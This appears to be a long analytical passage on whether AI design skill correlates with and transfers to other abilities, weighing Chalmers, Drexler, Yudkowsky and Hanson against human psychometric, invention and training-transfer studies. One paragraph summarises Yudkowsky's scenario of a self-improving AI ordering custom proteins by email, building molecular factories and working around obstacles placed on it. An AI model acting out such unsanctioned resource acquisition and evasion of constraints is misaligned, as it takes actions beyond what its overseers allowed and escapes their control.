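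Chalmers answers some of these difficulties in his reply to several commentators, who objected that human intelligence depends on having a body and growing up in a culture. He says that AI designers can simply build these in, by giving a system a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems, or by simulating the whole environment. He concedes that simulating the environment may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. Building these in may also take more time, since robots in the real world can learn only as fast as things happen there. This delay wouldn't affect Chalmers's argument, which allows centuries, but it would undermine the expectation that a complete range of superhuman abilities will arrive within a year or two of the first AI designer.

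### Wanting to build it

If G and H are directly correlated, H rises with G even if no one intends it, but the indirect route requires someone to decide to build H into a system. Chalmers includes this condition when he says that happiness may explode if the designers "choose to manifest" their capacity to create happy systems.

Building an offshoot also uses computers and effort that could go into the next designer. If a company's AI systems work only on making better AI researchers, H′ for medicine may rise a thousandfold without anyone building a better doctor. Commercial demand would probably get the better doctor built, but it's less clear who would pay for a wiser system. The designers' values could help, because Chalmers expects systems that value scientific progress to naturally create successors that value it too.

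The same condition gives people a chance to leave out abilities they consider dangerous. Chalmers discusses AI that is good at the tasks people need help with but lacks features such as autonomy. He suspects this approach would be unstable in the long run, because someone will eventually create systems with a more human range of capacities, even if only by copying brains. He allows that limited systems might be a useful first step.

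### Design capacity as a bundle

So far we have treated G as a single ability, but building AI involves writing code, choosing experiments, interpreting the results, and managing money, people and computers. A system that did all of this much better than people would have to be good at several things we care about for other reasons, including parts of science and planning. So G and H must be somewhat correlated, at least for those abilities.

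The bundle also creates a risk that the ability that improves most slowly will hold back research. Suppose each experiment takes a laboratory 20 working days, one task after another: 10 days to write the code, 4 to choose what to test, 4 to judge the results and 2 to arrange the computers. An AI that codes ten times as fast as people cuts the total to 11 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. If the laboratory then builds an AI that codes ten times faster again, the total falls to 10.1 days. However fast coding becomes, the other tasks still take 10 days, so faster coding alone can at most double the speed of research. If the first AI had instead made all four tasks ten times faster, and the second had done the same again, an experiment would take 2 working days and then about an hour and a half.

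Chalmers's correlation obstacle could not last long in this laboratory, because AI research is itself a scientific problem and weak judgement soon limits the speed of the whole process. Weak links make an intelligence explosion less likely to get going, but they also mean that one which does get going will be broader. (This is the case in which G and H have to amplify each other.)

The guarantee covers only the abilities that AI research uses, and only in the form in which it uses them. A system may learn to judge experiments that finish overnight without learning to judge a ten-year drug trial. Peacemaking isn't one of the tasks of AI research, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

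The 10-day floor is also less firm than it looks. If writing code takes almost no time, a laboratory can try fifty ideas instead of thinking carefully about which one is best. It would then need many more computers, so computing power might become the limit instead. How far one ability can substitute for another and how large any gap is between engineering skill and research judgement in current AI systems are both empirical questions.

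### Does the designer have to be general?

In the laboratory example, the four abilities could be spread across several systems. Eric Drexler, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, bases his account of advanced AI on this point. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects to imagining superintelligence as a single mind with goals. He starts instead from research and development, which he described in slides from the same year as "a bunch of tasks to automate". In his account, automating AI research leads to recursive improvement of the technology, and eventually to what he calls comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that can perform any task people want done, including developing new services. This process may also produce agents with goals of their own, but Drexler said in a 2018 talk at EA Global that they are products and have no central role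 in it.

On this picture, there may be no single AI designer whose skill at diplomacy we could assess, so the useful question is whether the collection as a whole can produce a diplomatic service when someone orders one. This is the H′ argument with an industry in place of the individual designer, so the same conditions apply. Services would arrive sooner where tests are cheap and customers are willing to pay. The report's abstract describes the automation of human tasks as incremental but potentially thorough, which fits most abilities arriving eventually, but at different times. Language models have since blurred the contrast with a general system, because one model now performs many services. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later look back at the report, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

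Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects generality to matter much more. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky observes that people invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or rewrite the algorithms those brains run. If one kind of brain could do all that, an improvement to the underlying algorithms might help with everything at once. He also thinks that human evolution shows no sign of sharply diminishing returns, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. (He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".)

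The explosion scenario in his paper relies heavily on this generality. An AI improves its own software, becomes smart enough to solve protein structure prediction, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, uses them to build molecular factories and then makes faster processors. At each step, skill at self-improvement has to turn into skill at something else. Yudkowsky would probably reply to the weak-link example that a capable agent won't just wait at a bottleneck. He contrasts an AI with a nuclear reactor, where the uranium doesn't try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod, whereas a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle. A coder with poor judgement could work on building better judgement. This is a good reply if the coder can recognise better judgement once it has built it.

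The case for generality rests partly on how intelligence is defined. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), following Yudkowsky, define it as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly how well a system achieves its aims across many fields given the resources it uses. An intelligence explosion in this sense is broad by definition, as it was for Good. Whether improving AI design raises this kind of intelligence remains an open question.

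The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single theory could improve all the parts of a mind together. He and Yudkowsky debated online in late 2008 whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, and he returned to the subject in a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion". He imagines somebody discovering the basic theory of betterness and using it to make all sorts of things better, including their own ability to make things better. This sounds silly because "better" is a label for countless improvements that have little in common, and Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is a similar label. He compares minds to cities, whose many interdependent parts improve gradually.

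Yudkowsky describes a view in which AI progress comes mostly from the whole world economy and no one agent contributes more than a tiny fraction. He attributes this view roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. On this view, abilities would still improve together, because different people and machines work on different ones and trade the results, but one system could not raise them all by getting better at one thing.

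Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the work of building one ability carries over to the next. AlphaZero partly supports each side. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and reached superhuman strength in all three, which is the sort of general design improvement that Yudkowsky has in mind. But it trained a separate network for each game, so the designers' H′ rose in three games at once while each system they built could play only one. All three games also have rules that decide the winner, which diplomacy lacks, so AlphaZero is weak evidence of how much of the work would carry over to diplomacy.

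## Human test scores and careers

Whether skill at building AI goes with other abilities is easiest to check in people, because people still help design every AI system and psychologists have measured human abilities for more than a century. The most relevant studies cover who learns to program well, who takes out patents and what mathematically gifted children go on to do. None measures skill at building AI directly.

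### How closely mental tests correlate

People's scores on two different mental tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, according to a summary of the human research in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), which cites Detterman and Daniel (1989) and Walker and colleagues (2023). The paper also cites Deary and colleagues (2009) for the finding that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test scores.

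The two ranges are similar because they describe nearly the same fact. Suppose every pair of tests in a battery correlates at exactly 0.5. The correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings on the general factor, so each loading must be √0.5, or about 0.71. The share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for is the square of its loading, which is also 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions. If you pick two people at random, the one who did better on one test also did better on the other about two times in three. Of those who score two standard deviations above average on one test, about one in eight is below average on the other. The general factor predicts performance on a test better than any other single test does. Someone two standard deviations above average on the factor will on average score 1.4 standard deviations above average on each test,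 with a 2 per cent chance of falling below average on any given one.

At least half the variation remains. Psychologists attribute some of it to about 16 narrower factors, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and visual processing, and the rest to the peculiarities of each test and to luck. In the scheme that Ilić and Gignac use, computer programming counts as specialised knowledge, as does European history, so a programming score partly reflects what someone has studied.

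Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found a general factor, and so a positive manifold, in many human cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

### Who learns to program

Chalmers gave programming as an example of a self-amplifying capacity and a specific reasoning ability as an example of a target. Several research groups have measured almost the same pair of abilities in people.

Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020), in *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, studied 36 young adults who had never programmed and who took ten 45-minute sessions of an online course in the programming language Python. Before the course, the participants took tests of fluid reasoning, aptitude for foreign languages, numeracy and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The researchers then measured how quickly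 each person got through the lessons, how well they could write a program to play rock-paper-scissors, and how many of 50 questions about Python they could answer. The main correlations were these:

| Test taken before the course | Speed of learning | Quality of the program | Knowledge of Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Language aptitude | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
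| Numeracy | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Updating of working memory | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

These correlations are about as high as those between ordinary mental tests, and those for fluid reasoning are higher. But the sample was only 36 people, so a correlation of 0.71 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.84, and the exact order of the predictors is uncertain.

Prat and colleagues also concluded that numeracy matters much less for programming than educators assume. In their combined analysis, reasoning and working memory explained 34 per cent of the variation on average, language aptitude 17 per cent and numeracy only 2 per cent. But in the column for the quality of the program, language aptitude and numeracy have the same correlation, 0.54. The 2 per cent comes from stepwise regression, in which the best predictor is entered first and gets the credit for everything it shares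 with the others. Later predictors are credited only for what they add. Numeracy overlaps with reasoning and language, so it gets little credit. The low figure is useful to teachers deciding which test to use, but the good programmers in this sample were still clearly better with numbers than the others.

A larger study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language. In *The cognition of programming*, Graafsma and colleagues (2023) tested 282 students at the start of a 12-week introductory course at Macquarie University in Australia. They grouped logical reasoning, algebra and pattern recognition into a mathematical factor, and the learning of invented vocabulary and grammar into a language factor. When they used both factors together to predict programming performance at the end of the course, the mathematical factor had a coefficient of 0.49 for an independent programming test and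 0.54 for course grades. The language factor's coefficients were 0.06 and 0.00.

The margins of error on those figures are very wide. For the programming test, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.97 for the mathematical factor and from about −0.38 to 0.49 for language. This is partly because the two factors correlate with each other at 0.74, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. That correlation is more relevant to this report than the separate effects, because it shows that students who scored well on the mathematical factor also tended to be good at learning languages, whichever of the two mattered more for programming.

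The programming test was also rather unreliable. In an earlier study by the same group, Cronbach's alpha, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistent people's results are across a test's questions, was 0.29 for one version and 0.55 for the other. As a rule of thumb, a test's correlation with any predictor shouldn't be expected to exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If we take alpha as the reliability, the limits are 0.54 and 0.74, and a true correlation of 0.8 would show up as 0.43 on the first version and 0.59 on the second. Graafsma and colleagues suggest that the alphas may be low because programming consists of several distinct skills. If so, these limits are too low, but it is also a little less safe to treat programming as a single ability.

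Other studies mostly support a link with reasoning, but their findings on language are mixed. In a conference poster, Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reported that a combination weighted towards deductive reasoning and arithmetic, but not language comprehension, predicted what students knew after a programming course. *Toward Finding and Supporting Struggling Students in a Programming Course* (2024) describes a study by Endres and colleagues in which reading and spatial skills both correlated with programming after 11 weeks. It also describes research by Román-González and colleagues in which school pupils' "computational thinking" correlated moderately with reasoning and spatial ability and highly with problem-solving.

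*Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* raises the possibility that language helps people learn to program even if they don't need it to understand code later. This could help reconcile the results. It would fit Prat's complete novices, but it fits Graafsma's students less well because they were still learning too, although about half had programmed before.

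These studies therefore support Chalmers's example well for human beginners. But writing a game of rock-paper-scissors is much simpler than designing an AI system, and none of the studies measured whether participants could choose a promising research question.

### Who becomes an inventor

Patents are a crude measure of design skill, but they record real inventions and are numerous. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax records and to the school test scores of about 430,000 children in New York City. By 2014, when the children were aged 28 to 35, 452 of them had been named as inventors on a patent or patent application.

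Maths scores in third grade, at about age eight, strongly predicted which children would become inventors. English scores did too, but they added nothing beyond what maths scores predicted. By contrast, when predicting who would reach the top 1 per cent of incomes, English and maths scores each improved the prediction made from the other.

Only about one child in 1,000 became an inventor, and when an outcome is that rare, its correlation with test scores is tiny even if the scores predict it well. For illustration, if future inventors scored one standard deviation above their classmates on average, with the same bell-shaped spread, the correlation between maths scores and inventing would be about 0.03. Yet a child two standard deviations above average would be about four and a half times as likely as children overall to become an inventor. Many other achievements, such as founding a company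 or winning a war, are similarly rare, so a small correlation with a test score doesn't show that ability is irrelevant to them.

Ability alone was far from enough to make someone an inventor, however. Among children whose parents were in the top fifth of incomes in the sample, 1.93 per 1,000 became inventors, compared with 0.52 per 1,000 of the rest. Bell and colleagues calculated that the poorer children's rate would have risen only to 0.96 if their third-grade maths scores had matched those of the richer children. Among richer children, high scorers were much more likely to become inventors than low scorers, but among poorer children a high score made little difference. Boys and girls had almost identical scores in third grade, yet 82 per cent of 40-year-old American inventors are men.

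What children saw around them also affected what they invented. About 18 in 1,000 children of inventors became inventors, against 2 in 1,000 other children. Nearly 1 in 1,000 children of inventors patented in exactly their father's class of technology, compared with fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the most similar other class. A gene that helped people invent amplifiers would probably also help them invent antennas, so Bell and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure.

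The link between parents' income and invention may partly reflect parents' education. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, in *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention*, studied 1.45 million people in Finland, where incomes are relatively equal and social mobility is high. Children of richer parents were still more likely to invent, but much of the association disappeared after controlling for parents' education.

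A poor child with brilliant maths scores may have the capacity to invent but never use it. In Chalmers's terms, poverty is then a manifestation obstacle. Because of such obstacles, careers tend to understate how closely the underlying capacities go together. They can also overstate it, because a rich family may buy both good maths teaching and an introduction to an engineering firm.

### Gifted children and the direction of their gifts

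If all abilities were perfectly correlated, very able people would differ only in their overall level of ability. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed 2,409 Americans in the top 1 per cent of ability for more than 25 years to see what mattered besides that overall level. The participants had taken the SAT, a university entrance examination, by the age of 13. Because the test is meant for much older pupils, it could distinguish between children who would all have scored near the maximum on an ordinary school test.

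Park and colleagues calculated each child's "level", the sum of the maths and verbal scores, and "tilt", the maths score minus the verbal score. Even within the top 1 per cent, level contributed significantly to creative accomplishment in adulthood. A tilt towards maths was associated with scientific and technical innovation, and a tilt towards verbal ability with accomplishment in literature and the humanities.

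The existence of tilt doesn't contradict the general factor, as a little algebra shows. Call the maths and verbal scores M and V, and give them the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r. Then

$$\mathrm{SD}(M+V)=\sigma\sqrt{2(1+r)}, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(M-V)=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

At r = 0.5, level has a standard deviation of 1.73σ and tilt has one of σ, so about a third of people have two scores that differ by at least one standard deviation. Even at r = 0.8, tilt has a standard deviation of 0.63σ. Tilt and level are also uncorrelated under these assumptions, so knowing that someone is exceptionally able overall doesn't help you predict which of their two scores is higher.

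Preferences may explain part of the effect of tilt. A child who loves maths will practise it, score better on it and later choose a career that uses it. Researchers can't separate the liking from the ability using SAT scores alone. Either way, very able people ended up doing quite different work. Something similar could happen with AI systems if designers respond to a system's early strength in programming by training it on more programming.

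### Weaker links

The tests and careers discussed so far involve fairly similar abilities, and the links are looser where the abilities differ more. Kaufman (2013) found that cognitive ability and intellectual engagement went with creative achievement in the sciences, while emotional and aesthetic engagement went with creative achievement in the arts. A composer needs to be able to tell whether a piece is moving, which pattern puzzles don't test.

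This is in some tension with the results from the gifted cohort, in which verbal scores helped predict literary success. Literature may depend on tested abilities more than music or painting does. Ability may also matter less among ordinary people who paint or write than among those who publish novels.

Chalmers's guess that intelligence correlates less strongly with wisdom than with calculation is harder to check, because researchers usually have to score wisdom with questionnaires or judges. As with the unreliable programming test, noise in the scores pulls the correlation towards zero. So a low correlation between intelligence and a wisdom questionnaire could mean that clever people are often unwise, or that the questionnaire measures wisdom poorly.

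### What selection does to a correlation

Most people who design AI have already passed through universities, exams and job interviews. Comparing them only with one another makes abilities look less connected than they are, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Take a population in which scores on tests X and Y both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5. A person's expected score on Y is then half their score on X, with scatter around it of √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87. Now look only at a group whose scores on X have half the spread, a standard deviation of 0.5. The part of Y that follows from X now has a standard deviation of only 0.25, while the scatter is still 0.87. The total spread of Y in the group is √(0.25² + 0.87²), or about 0.90, and so the correlation is

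$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{0.25}{0.90} \approx 0.28$$

Nothing about the link has changed. One extra point on X still goes with half an extra point on Y. The correlation falls because the differences in X have shrunk and everything else that affects Y varies as much as before. The same arithmetic runs backwards, so a correlation of 0.2 in a group with half the normal spread implies about 0.38 in the whole population. (All this assumes that the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and that membership of the group depends on X alone.)

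Selecting people on the sum of the two scores has a stronger effect. A candidate who is weak on X can get in only by being strong on Y, which creates an apparent trade-off among those selected, even though none exists in the population. If both scores follow bell curves, the correlations are as follows.

| Group | Selected on X alone | Selected on X + Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.33 | 0.04 |
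| Top 10 per cent | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.18 | −0.55 |

This is why impressions of colleagues are poor evidence. If a leading laboratory hires only the top 1 per cent by combined ability, people there would see that the best programmers write badly, even if good programmers in general write better than other people. They might then conclude that the two skills conflict. The same doubt applies to Thorstad's remark about Turing's contemporaries, because most of the people anyone would compare with Turing had already got into Cambridge or a similar university.

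Range restriction also affects the programming studies. Two-thirds of Graafsma's students were studying engineering or information technology, so their mathematical ability probably varied less than it does in the general population. The correlations could well be higher in an unselected group.

### Do abilities separate at the top?

Range restriction lowers a correlation without changing the underlying link, but the link itself may also weaken as ability rises. Charles Spearman, who discovered the general factor, suspected this in the 1920s, and psychologists call the idea Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that mental tests correlate most strongly in groups with low IQs.

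A fair test must distinguish real separation between abilities from the effect of range restriction. Comparing gifted pupils with the whole population can't do this, because range restriction alone will lower the correlations in the gifted group. It is better to split the population at the average and compare the two halves. If the link is equally strong throughout and both halves are equally spread out, the correlation will be 0.33 in each half, as in the table above. A lower figure in the upper half suggests real separation. The tests must also be hard enough, because if many able people get every question right, their scores bunch together at the top and that alone lowers the correlation.

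Whatever the size of the effect, the general factor appears at all levels of ability, according to Ilić and Gignac, who cite Detterman and Daniel and a 2022 paper by Breit and colleagues. Differences in ability within the top 1 per cent also matter, which suggests the same conclusion. Similarly, among children from rich families, those with very high maths scores were much more likely to invent than those with lower scores.

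For Chalmers's argument, a link that weakens at the top matters much less than one that disappears. Suppose that each standard deviation of design skill brings half a standard deviation of diplomacy up to two standard deviations above average, and only 0.3 after that. Someone four standard deviations above average in design would then be expected to be 1.6 above average in diplomacy, instead of 2, so diplomacy would still loosely track design skill. If the link instead fell to zero after two standard deviations, expected diplomacy would stop at 1 however good the designer became, and the tracking would end. Studies of people are much better at ruling out a zero link within the human range than at showing what happens beyond it.

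### One species, and a narrow range

The human range of ability is small compared with the increase an intelligence explosion requires. In Prat's experiment, the fastest learner got through the lessons about two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. If we treat learning speed as a rough measure of ability, AI systems that improved by 10 per cent per generation would cover that whole range in under ten generations. They would need another 39 or so to reach the 100-fold increase in Chalmers's example. Applying findings about people to those later systems would therefore mean extrapolating far beyond the range of ability observed.

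Almost everyone who learns to program has already learned to talk, make friends and plan a day. An AI system may not learn abilities in that order, or learn all of them. A correlation among people therefore can't show how closely abilities would go together without that shared background.

Comparing people also can't show whether improving one ability improves others, however much the people differ. *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning* reports that programmers did better than people with no programming experience on the harder puzzles involving shapes, but not on verbal or numerical reasoning. Programming may have improved their reasoning about shapes, or people who are good with shapes may be more likely to take up programming. An intelligence explosion depends on the first possibility, and testing it requires teaching people one ability and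 then measuring whether their other abilities change.

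## Training studies and generational change in people

Psychologists have been teaching people one skill and testing them on others for more than a century. They call it near transfer when training improves a closely related skill, as when algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer when it improves a loosely related one, as when algebra helps with Chinese. If AI systems train their successors only in AI design, those successors will need far transfer to become better doctors or diplomats.

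### Chess, music and memory exercises

Chess seems a good place to look for far transfer. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. Chess may exercise memory and concentration, which then help with everything else, or clever people may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

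Sala and Gobet pooled experiments in which children were taught chess or music, or did working-memory exercises. Afterwards, the trained children scored higher than untrained children on other mental tests and in school subjects, by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. An advantage of 0.34 means the average chess-trained child did better than about 63 per cent of untrained children.

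However, many of these experiments used a passive control group, which carries on as usual. The trained children know they are getting something special, and novelty and the expectation of improvement may raise their scores even if the training does nothing. An active control group does some other new activity, so it should get the same boost. For music, the advantage was 0.25 standard deviations against passive control groups and 0.03 against active ones. For working memory training, it fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess experiment had an active control group, and it found an advantage of 0.10. The memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 even against active controls, but the improvement didn't extend beyond memory tasks.

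In *Cognitive Training* (2022), Gobet and Sala argue that an active control group's activity should be as demanding and convincing as the training, and should lack only the ingredient that is supposed to help. A laboratory in Padua reported unusually large benefits from memory training in older adults, but its control participants often just filled in biographical questionnaires. Another study used the same training but gave its control group a demanding visual search task, and found a small near transfer and no far transfer.

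Gobet and Sala also combined 14 meta-analyses with about 22,000 participants, which covered video games as well as chess, music and memory training. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations across all the studies, but 0.00 when they kept only active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to get published more often. Au and colleagues dispute that the type of control group matters, because they found no meaningful difference between passive and active ones. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer. They have a stake in the dispute, but their second criticism is strong. If expectations mostly affect far transfer, mixing the two kinds would hide much of the difference between passive and active control groups.

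Even a correlation between *improvements* in two abilities doesn't show that raising one raises the other. Some researchers look for far transfer within the trained group. They find that the people who improve most on the memory exercises also improve most on reasoning puzzles, and conclude that one improvement caused the other. But someone who was tired for the first tests and rested for the last ones would improve on both, even if the exercises had no effect.

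The usual explanation for the lack of far transfer dates from 1901, when Woodworth and Thorndike proposed that training carries over from one task to another only to the extent that the two share elements. A chess master knows tens of thousands of configurations of pieces, and few of them are useful outside chess.

### Learning to program

Programming is closer to AI design than chess is and has more in common with other intellectual work. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) pooled 105 studies with about 9,000 participants, mostly schoolchildren, whose programming lessons lasted 25 hours on average. The table gives the advantage of those who learned to program, in standard deviations.

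| Ability tested | Advantage | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (near transfer) | 0.75 | 0.39 to 1.11 |
| All other abilities (far transfer) | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Creative thinking | 0.73 | 0.27 to 1.20 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.80 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 | 0.08 to 0.67 |
| Other school subjects | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
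| Reading and writing | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 |

The choice of control group matters here too, and it reduces the apparent conflict with Gobet and Sala. The far-transfer effect was 0.64 against untreated control groups but only 0.15 against groups that had some other kind of instruction. About 70 per cent of the results came from comparisons with untreated groups, so the average of 0.47 mostly reflects these weaker experiments. A few extreme results also inflate the figures. Without them, the advantage in creative thinking drops from 0.73 to 0.52. Some of the tests counted as far transfer were also close to what had been taught. Several studies, for example, taught children to draw shapes in the programming language Logo and then tested them on geometry.

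The remaining 0.15 may well be real. Scherer and colleagues point out that programmers break problems into parts and test their solutions, which is also useful in mathematics and science. It isn't much use in reading, where the pupils gained nothing.

If programming correlates with another ability at 0.5, as mental tests typically do with one another, someone 0.75 standard deviations better at programming should be about 0.38 better at the other ability. Programming lessons raised programming skill by 0.75 standard deviations but raised other abilities by only 0.15 in the better-controlled comparisons. The 0.75 and 0.15 come from largely different studies, so their exact ratio means little, but the lessons seem to have improved other abilities much less than the correlation would suggest.

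### What a year of school does

Twenty-five hours of lessons is very little compared with a childhood at school. More educated people do score higher on intelligence tests, but this may be because children who score well stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore pools only studies that try to separate this explanation from the effect of education itself. It estimates, from data on 615,812 people, that an extra year of education raises scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points (a standard deviation is 15 points).

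The size of the effect depends on the type of study. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, list the averages from that meta-analysis:

- 5.23 points a year in studies of children born just before or just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling.
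- 2.06 points in studies of reforms that made people stay at school longer. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory schooling in some districts before others, and its military later tested the young men.
- 1.20 points in studies that compare people with similar test scores in childhood but different amounts of later education.

The cutoff studies may give the highest figure partly because their tests more often covered material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. This was the case for 38 of their 86 results, compared with 8 of 56 in the other two groups.

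The lowest figure may still be too high. A childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so two people with the same score may differ in ability, and the abler one is more likely to go to university. The estimated effect of university then includes a difference that already existed. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this and for a crude adult test in one of the British datasets, they found a gain of 0.4 points for each year of higher education. The Norwegian result doesn't have this problem, because the timing of the reform was unrelated to pupils' ability.

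Schooling raises test scores, which chess lessons probably don't. It could raise the general factor, in which case every ability should rise in proportion to its loading on that factor, or it could raise many separate skills because schools teach many of them. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) compared these possibilities in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, using data from 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11 in 1947. At about 70 they took ten different tests, and scores on every pair correlated positively, at between 0.16 and 0.62.

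The researchers fitted three models, all of which adjusted for the score at age 11. In one, education affected the ten test scores only through the general factor. In another, it also affected some scores directly. The third, which had only direct effects, fitted best. In that model, education was linked to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly to memory for stories. It was not linked to scores on the other three, in which people had to hold and rearrange numbers, letters or positions in their heads.

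This is reasonable but not decisive evidence that education works through specific skills. All three models fitted well, and in one of the further checks the best-fitting model was only marginally better than the mixed model. Education also varied little in this group, with a standard deviation of just over a year. Nearly sixty years passed between the two rounds of testing, so any effect on the general factor could have faded by the second.

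If Ritchie and colleagues are right, many abilities can improve together without any of them improving the others. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school might improve reasoning because it demands more reasoning and memory than a job or unemployment usually does. But in that case, people would also be improving the abilities they practise.

### Three points a decade

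Average scores on intelligence tests have risen for generations, a trend called the Flynn effect. Chalmers puts the rise at three IQ points a decade. Better schooling is one possible cause.

A rise like this can be much larger for some abilities than for others without changing the correlations between them. If everyone in a new generation scores 10 points higher on pattern puzzles than they would have a generation earlier, while their vocabulary scores stay the same, the gaps between people's scores on each test don't change. Puzzle and vocabulary scores therefore correlate exactly as strongly as before.

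The actual rise seems to have been uneven. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, who concluded that the abilities that improved tended to have lower loadings on the general factor. A rise in the general factor would have produced the opposite pattern. If it rose by one standard deviation, scores on a test with a loading of 0.9 would rise by 0.9 standard deviations, and scores on a test with a loading of 0.6 by only 0.6. So abilities that correlate among people alive at the same time have risen at different rates across generations.

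Robin Hanson used the Flynn effect to argue that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He thought rising test scores and cultural development would eventually lead to arbitrarily high intelligence, with or without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that Hanson was ignoring how long this would take. At three points a decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years. That is six standard deviations, so the average person would then score as high as about one person in a billion does now. This gain would still be far smaller than the gap between humans and mice, which is the scale Chalmers has in mind. Hanson thought cultural growth could help produce an increase on that scale within centuries, since it had done so over the last 100,000 years, but Chalmers saw no argument for such an enormous speed-up.

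The calculation of 90 points assumes that intelligence as a whole is rising. If the uneven pattern continued for 300 years, people would become extraordinarily good at some parts of an intelligence test and much less so at others. Their average score would still rise by 90 points, but we could infer little from it about their science or diplomacy.

### Why there has been no teaching explosion

Countries have trained generation after generation of teachers without setting off the "teaching explosion" of the superteacher parody, although teaching seems self-amplifying because good teachers can train other teachers. Even if better teaching accounted for the whole Flynn effect, that would be a steady gain of three IQ points a decade.

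Apart from the limits of the brain and the imperfect passing on of a teacher's skill, Chalmers sees a difficulty in getting the process started, since we know how to train ordinary teachers but have no obvious way to extend those methods to produce a superteacher. Another difficulty is that every pupil starts from the beginning. A superb mathematics teacher's pupils spend years reaching her level, and if they become teachers, their own pupils have to start over too.

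AI designers can change more than a teacher can. They can start a new system with a copy of everything its predecessor learned, and they can make it larger or change how it learns. Gobet and Sala cite considerable evidence that training can't increase people's working-memory capacity or their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so the training experiments mostly show what happens when people learn new skills without gaining capacity. They don't show what would happen if capacity grew, which might well help with many tasks at once.

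The human results are a better guide to an AI system that improves its successor only by giving it more programming practice. Such a system is much like the chess teacher, although it can assign far more than 25 hours of exercises.

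## Explanations of why abilities correlate, and whether they apply to machines

Chess players score higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but chess lessons seem to improve children's other abilities only a little. Something other than the lessons must therefore produce most of the correlation, and whether machines would show a similar correlation depends on what that cause is. Psychologists have proposed four main mechanisms: a common cause behind every ability, overlap between the processes that different tests use, growth in one ability that aids growth in others, and a shared bottleneck.

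### A common cause

Charles Spearman thought the general factor reflected a real quantity, which he called mental energy. On this view, people with more of it tend to do better at everything, so all test scores correlate.

Researchers have looked for a single cause of the general factor in the speed of mental operations, the efficiency of nerve cells, the size of the brain and the capacity of working memory. All of these correlate with test scores, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence in adults. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) reports that the condition of the brain's white matter, its long-distance wiring, explains only 10 per cent of the variance in the general factor.

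The common cause doesn't have to be an ability. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of the general factor, suggested that it reflects how fast mental operations run, and denied that it was itself a mental process. Similarly, a faster processor speeds up both a computer's spreadsheet and its chess program, even if they share no code.

### Overlapping samples

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any common cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

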